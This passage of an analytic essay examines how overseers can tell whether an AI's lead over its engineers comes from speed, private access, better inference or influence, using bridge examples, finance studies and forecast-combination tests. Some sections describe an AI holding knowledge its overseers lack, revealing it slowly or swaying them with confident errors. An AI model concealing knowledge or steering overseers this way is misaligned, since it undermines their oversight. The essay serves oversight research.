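The proof assumes that each party reacts to a fact in the same way however it arrives, but real parties might not. The AI might make bigger revisions after photographs than after written reports. The log would then contain a clue, but the analyst could use it only by knowing the AI's habits from another source. Similarly, if the AI always revises its belief on Mondays and the highways authority publishes only on Mondays, that is evidence of speed, but the analyst needs the publication calendar as well as the log to see it.

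Fitting a model with a hidden stream of news doesn't solve this problem because, as Elvira points out, many hidden structures fit the same two series equally well. Software that searches for the simplest structure will still return one, but it selects that structure for its simplicity, not because it fits the data better.

Finance has a close precedent. Back, Crotty and Li (2017), in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets*, modelled a trader who has private information on some days and not on others. They proved that, in their model, the daily balance of buy and sell orders doesn't reveal how often the trader is informed. When private information is more common, the trader is informed on more days, but each order moves the price further, so the trader trades less aggressively. These two effects cancel, and the order balance has the same distribution whether private information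 arrives on 10 percent of days or 50 percent. Adding prices to the data solves the problem, because prices respond more strongly to orders when private information is more common. The bridge proof is simpler because it doesn't need anyone to behave strategically, but it also suggests collecting a different kind of data.

### Mixtures and very short leads

A lead can also be part private access and part speed. Let $L$ be the length of the lead, $k$ the time from the AI's move to publication, and $r$ the time from publication to the engineers' move:

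$$L = k + r$$

The log gives only $L$. A five-day lead could mean that the contractor took two days to file the photographs and the engineers took three to open them. Every other split of the five days gives the same two series, and so does a mixture in which the AI receives some facts privately and reads others in the archive. The private part of a measured lead can therefore be anything from zero to the whole lead.

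An outside assumption can narrow the range. Bond (2025), in *How well do financial prices aggregate dispersed information?*, faces a similar problem in separating two reasons why investors know more than an outside analyst. Investors have their own information about future dividends, and they know something about shifts in demand for shares, which helps them interpret the price. Bond uses prices and dividends to estimate the total advantage, but can only put bounds on each part, and those bounds require assuming that investors want fewer shares as the price rises.

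For the bridge, a useful assumption is that the engineers need at least some minimum time $m$ to respond to anything. Then $r$ is at least $m$, and

$$k \le L - m$$

If the engineers can't convene in less than two days, at most three days of a five-day lead can be private.

For the same reason, a lead shorter than the overseers' minimum reaction time must come from speed. Suppose the engineers revise their belief one hour after the AI does. If they always need two days to react, they must have received the fact well before the AI revised its belief, so the AI had no private access to it. But this conclusion depends on the two-day reaction time. The overseers include their tools, and an automatic alarm may respond within milliseconds. If the minimum reaction time is close to zero, an hour's lead could be an hour of private access.

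Some traders in financial markets have had private access for much less time than that. From 2007 to June 2013, Thomson Reuters sent the University of Michigan's index of consumer sentiment to a small group of paying clients at 9:54:58, two seconds before its wider release. Hu, Pan and Wang (2017), in *Early peek advantage?*, studied the effect on futures on the S&P 500 share index. Traders exchanged an average of 2,855 contracts in the first of those seconds, compared with 87 on days without news, and more than 80 percent of that second's price change came within 200 milliseconds. The traders who reacted this quickly had fast computers, but they had also bought a two-second head start. Hu and colleagues could identify the head start because they knew the release times, whereas an analyst with only the prices could easily have attributed the reaction to fast computers alone.

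IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014) describes a study of more than 18,000 documents filed with the US securities regulator. Subscribers to a direct feed received the documents an average of 10 seconds before they reached the public website. Quartz's *More evidence that Thomson Reuters data may be leaking out earlier* reports that high-frequency traders received a manufacturing index 15 milliseconds early because a clock was badly synchronised.

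Long leads are no easier to interpret than short ones. An AI could be three years ahead because it has a secret sensor or because nobody else has opened a public file.

### Better inference and influence

Better inference also produces the same series. The equations don't change if the strain readings behind each $u_t$ are in the archive by day $t$, and the AI works out what they imply on day $t$ while the engineers work it out five days later.

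In a fourth world, the AI knows nothing about the bridge. Each $u_t$ comes from a random number generator, and the engineers copy the AI's estimate after five days, with a small error, so the equation $O_t = A_{t-5} + f_t$ now describes actual copying. The AI's CS and IS are still 100 percent, so it ranks as the leader on both measures. Its shares in the earlier example of gradual adjustment would also be unchanged if its surprises were random and the engineers moved towards its estimate out of deference.

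People follow AI systems that are wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. When participants did not find out the correct answers, a model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and one that had always been right did no better, at 38 percent. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21 percent for the model that was always wrong and 67 percent for the one that was always right.

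Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which Shaw and Nave gave people a chatbot programmed to answer either correctly or with confident errors. They call accepting such answers uncritically "cognitive surrender". Engineers judging a bridge may be harder to sway than people answering puzzles. But engineers must wait years for feedback on a bridge's remaining life, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad adviser only when they got feedback.

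### Private knowledge without a lead

An AI can also know something its overseers don't and show no lead, most simply when the knowledge never affects its reported estimate. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the factual knowledge three language models expressed in their outputs with what researchers could extract from their internal workings. The internal method found more knowledge in all three, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. That knowledge was in the models' parameters, not in a private feed, but the result shows how much a log of answers can miss.

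An AI could also reveal what it knows slowly. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how an insider who knows a share's true value should trade. The insider's orders blend in with those of people trading for unrelated reasons, and the price gradually absorbs the private information, reflecting all of it only at the end of trading. Real investors have hidden their knowledge well enough that the standard measures failed to detect it.

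Suppose the AI learns on 4 March that the bridge has 22 years left rather than 30, and lowers its estimate by 0.2 years a day. On 9 March the contractor files the photographs, and the engineers immediately cut their estimate to 22. The AI's estimate is still 29 and takes another five weeks to reach 22. Lead-lag measures would tend to show the engineers leading, although the AI knew first. This can happen without the AI hiding anything, for example if its developers penalised sudden revisions during training.

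Caution has a similar effect. In *Uncertainty about What's in the Price* (Peress and Schmidt, 2023), investors with a private signal don't know whether others have already traded on it, so they look at recent prices. Good news that arrives just after a price rise may be stale, while good news that arrives after a fall is probably new. This uncertainty makes investors trade more cautiously, so their information reaches prices more slowly. Peress and Schmidt found that, among New York Stock Exchange shares from 1993 to 2014, greater uncertainty of this kind was associated with less information in prices before earnings announcements.

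An AI may not know whether its engineers have already allowed for a cracked bearing. Even if the AI is honest, asking it whether its information is private is therefore a poor substitute for checking a dated archive.

Some private facts never come out. If the contractor never files the photographs, the AI goes to 22 and the engineers stay at 30. After many such facts the two estimates drift apart, and IS and CS have nothing to measure. The Granger test also finds nothing, because the AI's past estimates don't help predict those of engineers who never learn what it knew. This may be the most important kind of private access, and Friedl and colleagues expect that some facts of interest will always be beyond developers' direct observation. The engineers' estimate can follow the AI's only if they eventually learn the fact or defer to the AI.

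### Data that separate the explanations

Adding outcomes to the log helps but leaves some questions open. *News or Noise?* (Chahrour and Jurado, 2018) defines two accounts of what people know as observationally equivalent if nobody could tell them apart even with a complete record of outcomes and of people's beliefs about them. In one account, people learn part of the future exactly, and in the other, they see all of it through noise.

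Suppose next month's change in lorry traffic is the sum of two independent, normally distributed causes, each with variance 1. One AI knows one cause exactly and nothing about the other. A second AI sees the total plus noise, each with variance 2, so its best forecast is half of what it sees. Both AIs' forecasts have variance 1 and covariance 1 with the outcome, so we can't tell from the forecasts and outcomes which AI knows one cause exactly and which sees a noisy total.

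Benati, Eisenstat and Koop reply in *Can News and Noise Shocks Be Disentangled?* (2018) that the equivalence disappears if the analyst can see the signal itself. In one of Chahrour and Jurado's examples, outcomes and beliefs give only two equations for three unknown variances, while outcomes and the signal give three, enough to solve for all three variances. An AI's signal is the input it receives, such as the robot's photographs, so an authority should log the AI's inputs as well as its answers.

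Four kinds of data help separate the explanations. Publication times show whether the relevant item was public when the AI moved. Outcomes show whether the AI's revisions had anything to do with the bridge. If the authority controls the AI's inputs, it can restrict the AI to the public archive in randomly chosen weeks and check whether the AI still leads. The fourth kind comes from a comparison solver, a separate team or model given the archive as it stood when the AI moved, the engineers' usual methods, and plenty of time.

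| Explanation | Publication time | Outcomes | AI restricted to the archive | Comparison solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster reaction | Before the AI moves | AI's revisions predict them | Lead remains | Reaches the AI's estimate |
| Private access | After the AI moves, or never | AI's revisions predict them | Lead disappears | Does not reach it |
| Better inference | Before the AI moves | AI's revisions predict them | Lead remains | Does not reach it without a better method |
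| Influence | No item supports the move | AI's revisions do not predict them | Lead remains | Does not reach it |

No column separates all four rows. Publication times don't distinguish faster reaction from better inference, and they can mislead. If a consultant publishes the temperature correction five days after the AI has worked it out, the conclusion enters the archive after the AI's belief has moved, so the AI appears to have had private access. Restricting the AI to the archive would show that it didn't need private information, because it would still find the correction.

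Knowing the outcomes mainly helps show whether one belief series influenced the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* uses outcomes in this way. After ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts on Metaculus shifted slightly towards language models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. That could mean that people were copying the models, or that both were approaching the truth. In a regression that included the eventual outcomes, the human forecasts had moved towards the truth, with no clear extra pull towards the models. The estimated extra pull was 0.023 (95 percent interval −0.027 to 0.073), but the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, so some influence is still possible.

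The outcome must also be one the engineers can't cause. If the AI predicts when the bridge will close, and the engineers close it because they believe the AI, even a baseless prediction will come true. A later measurement of the crack would be a fairer test.

Hu and colleagues came close to controlling the inputs, because Thomson Reuters suspended its early release in July 2013. While the early release was running, the futures price finished adjusting within the first second. After the suspension, it kept drifting for four more seconds. A comparable index that never had an early release showed drift in both periods, so the change probably came from ending the scheme. An authority can make the same comparison by switching the robot's feed on and off. If the AI's lead over the engineers falls from five days to two when the feed is off, the feed accounts for about three of the five days, and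 the remaining two could still come from speed, better inference or influence.

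## Checking a lead against the dated public record

Publication times are probably the easiest of these data to collect, because most archives already date what they receive. An authority can use a dated record to test whether public news accounts for the AI's lead over its engineers.

### Building the record

The analyst first lists every public item about the bridge and the earliest time the engineers could have read each one, which may differ from the date on the cover. For example, a report dated 1 March that reached the shared archive on 4 March became public on 4 March.

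Official release dates can also be too late. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects in High-Frequency Event Studies* (2024) cites evidence that news of decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, leaked to the media and private newsletters before the announcements, and that some financial institutions had preferential access to the Fed. If the engineers could have subscribed to such a newsletter, the newsletter's date is the one to use. If the news travelled only through personal contacts, people with those contacts had private access until the official release.

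Each item then needs a score for how far it should move the estimate. An inspection that finds what everyone expected shouldn't move it, so the score should depend on how much the finding differs from expectations. Economists usually score a statistical release this way, by subtracting the forecast from the published figure. For the bridge, an engineer who has not seen the AI's estimate could write down what she expects a report to find before reading it, and afterwards write down how many years the difference should move the estimate. The AI under test shouldn't do the scoring, because its own conclusions would then enter the record as if they had already been public.

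Finally, the analyst marks whether each of the AI's revisions came before or after the item that would justify it. In a busy archive, some item precedes every revision, so it can be too easy to find one that seems to justify it. Whoever decides which items could justify a cut of eight years should therefore do so without knowing when the AI made such a cut.

### Adding the record to the Granger regression

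Let $n_t$ be the total score of the items that became public on day $t$. The long regression becomes

$$o_t = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \beta_k\, o_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \delta_k\, n_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{p} \gamma_k\, a_{t-k} + \eta_t$$

and the short one leaves out only the AI's revisions, $a_{t-k}$. The test now asks whether the AI's past improves a prediction that already uses the engineers' own past and the public record up to the day before.

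In the earlier delayed-news example, the AI took one day to absorb each day's news and the engineers took three. The AI's past explained 25 percent of the variance of the engineers' revisions. Now suppose the archive received each piece of news on the day it arose. The record then contains $u_{t-3}$, the news that the engineers are reacting to today, and by itself explains half the variance of their revisions. The other half is the engineers' own noise, which the AI's past can't predict, so adding the AI's past to the record explains no more of the variance.

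Now suppose the news reached the archive three days late, on the day the engineers made their revision. Yesterday's record does not contain $u_{t-3}$, so it does not help predict the engineers' revision today. The AI's revision from two days ago does contain $u_{t-3}$, so the AI's past revisions still explain 25 percent.

The regression has to include enough past days. If the analyst includes only the last two days of a complete record, $u_{t-3}$ is missing again, and an AI that is merely fast will look as if it had a secret source.

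The regression also overlooks private access that ends before the engineers move. If the archive received the news two days after it arose, the AI had it privately for a day. But the record contained it by the time the engineers reacted, so the AI's past adds nothing. To catch this, the analyst can test whether the AI's revisions predict what the archive will receive later. In the example, the AI's revision explains half the variance of the news that reaches the archive the next day, while a merely fast AI's revisions explain none of it. (Real reports often foreshadow one another, so this regression should include the past record too.)

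| When the archive receives the news | AI's contribution without the record | AI's contribution with the record | Share of later news that the AI's revisions explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day it arises | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Two days later | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Three days later | 25% | 25% | 50% |

### Short sellers and the news

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Heavy short selling in a stock tends to come before a fall in its price, so short sellers as a group seem to be ahead of other investors. To find out why, Engelberg, Reed and Ringgenberg (*How are shorts informed?*, 2011) matched short sales on the New York Stock Exchange from January 2005 to July 2007 with the Dow Jones archive of corporate news. They assigned any story that appeared after the 4 p.m. close to the next trading day.

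If short sellers mostly had private access, they should have traded before the news, but there was little sign that they did. Short sales made up 19.6 percent of trading volume on average. Their share of volume was only 0.3 percentage points higher on the day before negative news, or about 2,300 extra shares for the average stock. It also rose in the two days after the news.

Engelberg and colleagues then tested whether short selling predicted returns over the next 20 days, and whether it did so better on days with news. The link was about twice as strong when there was any news about the company, and about four times as strong when the news was bad. News days made up 22 percent of the sample but accounted for over 45 percent of the predictability. Market makers, who sell short to fill other people's orders, did not drive the result. Cheaper trading didn't explain it either, because trading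 costs rose around news. Engelberg and colleagues concluded that a substantial part of short sellers' advantage comes from skill at analysing public information.

That reading is reasonable, but more than half of the predictability fell on days without news, when short sellers may have been working through old reports or using private sources. Matching sales to news by day also hides short head starts. If a sale happens at 10 a.m. and the story comes out at 3 p.m. that day, the sale counts as a reaction to news that was not yet public. Daily matching would also have missed the two-second early release of consumer sentiment data.

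An average over all news can also hide anticipation of particular kinds of news. Earlier studies had found informed short selling in the five days before earnings announcements, and an increase in short selling before the public learned that a company had misrepresented its finances. *Short Seller Skills in the Global Context* (Gorbenko, 2022) examined share loans from 29 countries between 2007 and 2021. Heavy shorting on days with positive news, when prices tend to overreact, predicted a fall in returns about ten times as large as the fall predicted by heavy shorting on days without news. Shorting before news generally predicted little, but the effect was more than three times as strong before earnings news as before informative news in general. An authority should therefore split its record by type of item, since an AI might only be faster with traffic counts but have private access to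 bearing inspections.

### The leftover part of short selling

Boehmer, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Short Sellers Know?*, looked for private information directly. They scored news stories by how positive or negative each sounded, then regressed each stock's short selling on its news score and other public variables such as company size, recent returns and trading volume. They attributed the part of short selling that the regression predicted to public news, and the remainder to private information. Both parts predicted lower returns. The remainder predicted them more strongly around earnings announcements and analysts' actions, especially when an analyst was about to change a recommendation.

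The regression explained only about 6 percent of the variation in short selling, so nearly all of it counted as private. If a short seller traded on a worrying footnote in a public filing, her trade counted as private if no journalist wrote about the footnote, and most of it probably still did if a journalist wrote about it in neutral language. The result shows that short sellers know something the news score doesn't capture, but that information may well be public.

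The link with analysts' recommendations is better evidence of private access, because short sellers seem to have anticipated something that wasn't yet public. Even so, Boehmer and colleagues list several ways it could arise. Analysts may tip off short sellers, short sellers may share their research with analysts, or both groups may independently recognize that the same share is overpriced. An AI could likewise anticipate next week's inspection report because it had a leaked draft, or because it had worked out from old strain readings what the inspectors would find. Reading the public record faster therefore can't explain the prediction of later news, but either private access or better inference could.

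### The Federal Reserve's supposed secret

Macroeconomists have had a similar argument about the Fed for longer. Textbook theory predicts that when the Fed unexpectedly raises interest rates, private forecasters will lower their forecasts of economic growth, because borrowing has become more expensive. Some studies found that forecasters raised their growth forecasts instead. One explanation, called the Fed information effect, is that forecasters take the rate rise as a sign that the Fed knows the economy is stronger than they thought.

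The case that the Federal Reserve has an information advantage began with Romer and Romer (1996), *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates*. They compared the Fed's internal inflation forecasts with commercial ones and found that the Fed had considerable information about inflation that commercial forecasters lacked. Despite the title, this advantage need not have come from access to private data. In the 2000 version, they noted that the Fed spends far more on forecasting than any commercial firm and so "is able to produce superior forecasts from publicly available information", in which case its advantage would be better inference.

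In 2018, Nakamura and Steinsson then published the best-known evidence on growth. They measured the surprise in each of 120 announcements between 1995 and 2014 as the change in short-term interest rates over the 30 minutes around the announcement. They compared this with that month's change in the Blue Chip consensus, an average of forecasts from about 50 professional teams. A surprise tightening of one percentage point was associated with a rise of about 0.9 points in forecast growth.

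Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, reproduced this result but pointed out that the interest-rate surprise covers half an hour, while the forecast revision covers a month. Blue Chip surveys its forecasters in the first few days of the month, and the Fed's announcement comes on the 17th on average. In between, the government usually publishes its employment report. A strong report might lead the Fed to raise rates and the forecasters to raise their growth forecasts, even if the forecasters ignored the Fed. The employment report plays the same role as $u_t$ in the bridge example.

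Bauer and Swanson found that earlier public news explained between 12 and 20 percent of the variation in the surprises, depending on how they measured the surprises. Traders had also read the employment report, so interest rates should have adjusted to it before the Fed spoke, leaving only new information in the surprise. Bauer and Swanson think the adjustment was incomplete because traders repeatedly underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to economic news. In that case, the Fed knew its own habits better than traders did but had no special knowledge of the economy.

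An AI could surprise its overseers without knowing anything they don't. Suppose it controls a bridge's weight limit and, after a public inspection report, cuts the limit from 40 tonnes to 20 when the engineers expected 30. The engineers have learned that the AI is more cautious than they thought, but not necessarily anything new about the bridge.

### Putting the news back in

Bauer and Swanson's main regression has the same form as the one for the bridge:

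$$r_t = \phi + \theta\, s_t + \psi'\, n_t + \eta_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the month's revision to the forecast, $s_t$ is the Fed's surprise, and $n_t$ is a list of public news with its own coefficients $\psi$. The list includes surprises in employment, growth and inflation figures, as well as changes in share and commodity prices. It also includes some news from before the month began, because many forecasters take time to absorb it. Over 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, adding the news changed the estimated effect of a one-point surprise tightening as follows:

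| Forecast | Effect without the news | Effect with the news |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.33 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment | −0.39 | 0.33 |
| Inflation | 0.29 | −0.04 |

When the regression included the news, all three signs reversed to what textbook theory predicts, and it explained 42 percent of the variation in growth revisions, up from 1 percent. The original growth effect was already weak in this longer sample and statistically indistinguishable from zero. With the news included, the 95 percent interval for that effect runs from about −1.1 to −0.1, which excludes Nakamura and Steinsson's estimate of 0.9.

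One of the controls, an index of economic activity, drew partly on figures published after the Fed's announcement. If the Fed had known those figures in advance, including the index would have hidden a real private advantage. Bauer and Swanson repeated the analysis without it and reached the same conclusion. To avoid the same problem, the bridge regression uses the record only up to the day before the engineers move. A test of whether the AI's revisions predict later news has to cut off the record even earlier, before the AI moves.

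The coefficient $\theta$ combines two effects, since higher rates slow the economy even if they also reveal good news about it. Bauer and Swanson acknowledge that a larger ordinary effect could hide a small information effect. An AI that sets a bridge's weight limits has the same problem, because a lower limit may reveal a crack and also make the bridge last longer. An AI that only publishes estimates has this problem only if somebody acts on them.

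Recording the forecasters' predictions more often would directly address the timing mismatch. Acosta (2021) did something similar in *The Perceived Causes of Monetary Policy Surprises*, using the text of newspaper articles to measure revisions to growth forecasts. For the bridge, the engineers already give estimates before and after they see the AI's, which serves the same purpose.

### Asking the forecasters

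In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson wrote to the chief economists of all 52 forecasting teams in the Blue Chip panel, and 36 replied. They asked what the teams did with their growth forecasts when the Fed unexpectedly raised rates. Eighteen said they lowered them, 13 made no change, and five said it depended on other factors. Nobody said they raised them. Of the 34 who answered a question about the Fed's own published forecasts, 24 said they did not revise their forecasts in response.

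Professional forecasters have a reason to deny copying the Fed, because looking independent is good advertising. Bauer and Swanson removed that motive by promising confidentiality, but they accept that pride could still affect the answers. Engineers might be just as reluctant to admit that they follow an AI, so a survey of them would be a useful supplement to the log but a poor replacement.

That objection applies less to share prices. If a rate rise revealed good news about the economy, shares should fall less than usual or even rise. Bauer and Swanson examined the ten announcements that contributed most to the original growth result, and in nine of them shares moved in the opposite direction to the rate surprise within the half-hour. Shares fell about 8 percent per one-point tightening in these ten cases and 7 percent in the others. Ten cases are few, but an information effect should have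 been easiest to see in them.

From 1990 to 2013, the Fed's forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus, and the Fed was clearly more accurate only for current-quarter inflation. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* had already found that the Fed's advantage in Romer and Romer's data, which ended in 1991, shrank over the following decade.

### The replies since

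Jarociński and Karadi (2025), in *Disentangling Monetary Policy, Central Bank Information, and Fed Response to News Shocks*, allow for both explanations. They split the Fed's surprise into three parts:

$$i - E_M(i) = \alpha_F\,(x_F - x_M) + (\alpha_F - \alpha_M)\,x_M + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the actual interest rate minus the rate the market expected. $x_F$ is the Fed's view of the economy and $x_M$ is the market's. $\alpha_F$ is how strongly the Fed responds to the economy, and $\alpha_M$ is how strongly the market thinks it does. The first term is the information effect, and the second is Bauer and Swanson's response to news. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is a change in policy for unrelated reasons.

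To separate the information the Fed reveals from its response to public news, Jarociński and Karadi use share prices as well as the public record. Good news about the economy should push interest rates and shares up together, while unexpectedly strict Fed policy should push rates up and shares down. They applied this test to more than 600 Fed events, including speeches and minutes. The information effect remained in every version of the analysis, and a temporary boom followed it. In their main monthly results, the response to news had only a marginal effect.

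This is probably the best evidence that something like an information effect exists, but it isn't evidence that the Fed has access to private information. Jarociński and Karadi count it as information if the Fed applies a different economic model to public data, so $x_F - x_M$ includes better inference. The share-price result also has a rival explanation. In Ai and Hu's *A Model of Fed Information Effect* (2025), rates, share prices and growth forecasts rise together even though the Fed has no superior information, because investors are unsure of the Fed's long-run aims and try to learn them from its actions.

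*Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, by Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026), challenges a different part of Bauer and Swanson's argument. If old news predicts the Fed's surprises because traders misjudge the Fed, it should not predict rate movements when the Fed is silent. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams measured rate movements in the half-hour around inflation and employment releases, and found that older news predicted those too. They found no systematic pattern at 2 p.m. on the same days, when there was no major release. They argue that learning about the Fed's preferences is at best a partial explanation, and that markets revise their view of the economy after both Fed announcements and data releases.

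The predictable part was small, at most about 4 percent of the variation in their main results. Bauer and Swanson's regression also still holds, because omitted news biases the estimate whatever the reason it correlates with the surprises. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams weaken only the account of why traders were surprised. They describe the two explanations as to a large extent "observationally equivalent". This is the same problem as with the two belief series, and it remains even with decades of dated public news added.

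The Fed's own forecasts, which it publishes at only some meetings, are another possible source of information. Martinez and Sinclair (2025), in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand*, argue that these releases are a key source of the information in its surprises. That doesn't fit well with the 24 forecasters who said they ignored them, although traders may use the forecasts to work out what the Fed will do next. If Martinez and Sinclair are right, the Fed may be keeping its conclusions private between releases, rather than any data.

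In a keynote lecture, *The Past, Present, and Future of the “Fed Information Effect”*, Swanson (2025) rejected a large and constant information effect but accepted that an occasional one is compatible with his work with Bauer. He added evidence from the prediction exchange Kalshi, where forecasts of inflation, growth and employment fell after surprise tightenings, though the data go back only to 2021. He suspects the occasional shock is really a change in investors' appetite for risk. The dated record has therefore greatly weakened the original claim, and the remaining effect is smaller and harder to interpret.

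### Missing items

If the public record is incomplete, an AI that only reads public sources faster can seem to have a private one. Suppose this is true of the AI in the delayed-news example, and the analyst's record captures only half the variance of the news because nobody thought to include a contractor's website that carried the other half. After the regression controls for the record, the AI's past still explains 11 percent of the remaining variance. Over 200 days with three lags, the $F$ statistic would be about 8, against a threshold of about 2.7, so the analyst would report strong evidence of a private source that doesn't exist.

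Inaccurate scoring causes the same problem. If the record is complete but each score contains an error as large as the news itself, the AI's past again explains 11 percent. The sentiment scores in the short-seller study were presumably much less accurate than this.

To check for gaps in the record, the analyst can build it in stages. In the example, the AI's contribution falls from 25 percent with no record to 11 percent with half of it and zero with all of it. If the contribution keeps falling as the analyst adds sources, missing items may well explain the rest. A simple gap becomes less likely if the contribution stays at 25 percent after several rounds of additions.

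An authority can log every document and sensor reading that its AI receives, whereas economists can't list everything that a short seller or central banker has read. The analyst can then look up each logged input in the archive. If every input behind a revision was already public when the AI made the revision, the AI didn't need private access, however large its contribution to the regression.

### Public data without the conclusion

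Better inference can survive even a perfect record. Suppose the archive publishes two readings every day, one for strain and one for temperature. Each is either high ($+1$) or low ($-1$), with equal probability and independently of the other. The bridge's remaining life depends on their product:

$$u_t = x_t\, y_t$$

When both readings are high or both are low, the deck is behaving normally and the estimate should rise by a year. When the readings disagree, the estimate should fall by a year. The AI detects this at once, and the engineers work it out two days later.

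The strain and temperature readings explain nothing when an analyst adds them to the Granger regression, because neither reading alone correlates with the product. The AI's past still explains 25 percent of the engineers' revisions, just as it would if an inspection robot had sent it secret photographs. Checking the dates helps here because it shows that the readings were in the archive before the AI moved. But the dates would be the same if the AI had ignored the readings and used the photographs, so the analyst also needs the AI's input log.

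If the analyst adds the product of the two readings to the regression, the AI's contribution disappears. But to know that it belongs there, she has to draw the AI's conclusion herself. With only two readings, she might find it by trying every combination. An archive with a thousand sensors has 499,500 pairs, and the right conclusion may depend on more than two sensors. A flexible statistical model could search for such patterns automatically, but if it succeeded, it would have made the inference the engineers missed, which would not show that they could have made it themselves.

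## Checking whether an AI's forecasts improve on a market price

An analyst can evaluate an AI's conclusion without reproducing it, by waiting for the outcome and checking whether the AI's forecast would have improved on the one the overseers already had. Economists call this a test of forecast encompassing. One forecast encompasses another if, once you know the first, the second doesn't help you predict the outcome.

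The Granger test checks whether the AI's past estimates predict the engineers' next ones. The encompassing test uses one forecast from each party, made at the same moment, to predict the event itself. It works poorly for a bridge's remaining life, because nobody learns the answer for decades, but an authority could apply it to forecasts of a crack's length at next month's inspection. Most of the evidence so far comes from prediction markets, where many questions settle within weeks and the price can substitute for the overseers' forecast.

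### The regression and the best weights

Let $y$ be the outcome, $m$ the market's forecast and $a$ the AI's. The regression is

$$y - m = \alpha + \lambda\,(a - m) + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the market's error, and $a - m$ is the AI's disagreement with the market. If the disagreement does not help predict the error, $\lambda$ is zero and the market encompasses the AI. If $\lambda$ is 0.35, the best forecast lies 35 percent of the way from the market's forecast to the AI's. The constant $\alpha$ captures any constant bias.

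So $\lambda$ is also the AI's weight in the best combined forecast, $(1-\lambda)m + \lambda a$. Clive Granger worked out the formula for it with John Bates in 1969, the year he published his causality test. If neither forecast is biased,

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_m^2 - \rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a}$$

where $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances of the two forecasts' errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors.

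Suppose the market's error variance is 1.0, the AI's is 1.2 and the correlation is 0.7. Then $\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_a$ is 0.767, and

$$\lambda = \frac{1 - 0.767}{2.2 - 1.534} = 0.35$$

The error variance of the combined forecast is $1.2 \times (1 - 0.7^2)/0.666 = 0.92$, about 8 percent below the market's. The AI's forecasts are worse than the market's on their own, but combining the two still reduces the error because some of the AI's errors are in the opposite direction from the market's.

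An AI that copied the market price and added random error with a variance of 0.2 would also have an error variance of 1.2, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from the useful AI. But its errors would have a correlation of 0.91 with the market's, and the formula would give it a weight of zero.

With the numbers in the example, an analyst would need about 90 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result. An authority that asks one question a month would need more than seven years to collect that many.

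### Noise and deference

A positive weight doesn't prove that the AI knows something the overseers don't. Suppose both parties know the same things. Events that neither could foresee contribute 0.77 to each error variance, and each party adds noise of its own, with a variance of 0.23 for the overseers and 0.43 for the AI. The error variances are again 1.0 and 1.2, the correlation is again 0.7, and the AI gets the same weight of 0.35. Its forecast helps only because averaging the two forecasts cancels some of the noise.

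To check for this, the authority can ask several engineers to forecast separately and average their forecasts. If the AI has no extra knowledge, the weight on its forecast should fall towards zero as the noise in the engineers' forecasts averages out.

The test result also depends on whether the engineers had seen the AI's forecast. Suppose the AI's forecast should get a weight of 0.35 relative to the one the engineers made on their own. The engineers then see the AI's forecast and move part of the way towards it, and the analyst repeats the test with their revised forecast.

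| How far the engineers move towards the AI | Weight the AI still deserves |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 35% | 0 |
| 50% | −0.30 |

In the third row, the AI's forecast adds nothing only because the engineers have already made the best use of it. The negative weight in the last row means that they have deferred to the AI too much, so the best forecast moves their estimate away from the AI's. An authority that logs both of the engineers' estimates can therefore use the first estimate to measure what the AI knows and the second to measure whether the engineers trust it too much. With a market price, only the second test is possible, because some traders may already be using AI.

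### A system that lost to the market and still helped

For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The Brier score replaces the error variance in the formula.

*AIA Forecaster*, a November 2025 report from the investment firm Bridgewater, applies a version of the encompassing test to a system built from language models. Several agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervising agent then runs further searches to settle disagreements between them. Because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to 50 percent, a last step multiplies the log-odds by about 1.73, which raises a forecast of 60 percent to 67 percent. The researchers blocked the main prediction-market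 websites so that the system couldn't copy prices.

They tested it on 322 heavily traded markets in politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025, with forecasts at five dates for each. They also used 76 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). For each set, they found the mixture of AI and market forecasts that gave the lowest Brier score and scored that mixture on questions left out of the fit.

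| Questions | AI | Market | Mixture | Weight on AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) |
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI's forecasts were less accurate than the price, but the mixture gave them a third of the weight and beat the price by about 4 percent. By the formula above, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.81 between the two sets of errors. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI's forecasts were more accurate than the price, and adding the price made them slightly worse.

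The first result is good evidence that the AI contributed something, but it is weaker than the count of 1,610 forecasts suggests. The five forecasts about each market share an outcome, so the sample is closer to 322 independent questions, and an interval that treats the forecasts as independent will be too narrow. The regression also kept both weights between 0 and 1, so it could not have shown a negative weight.

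### Results against prices in 2026

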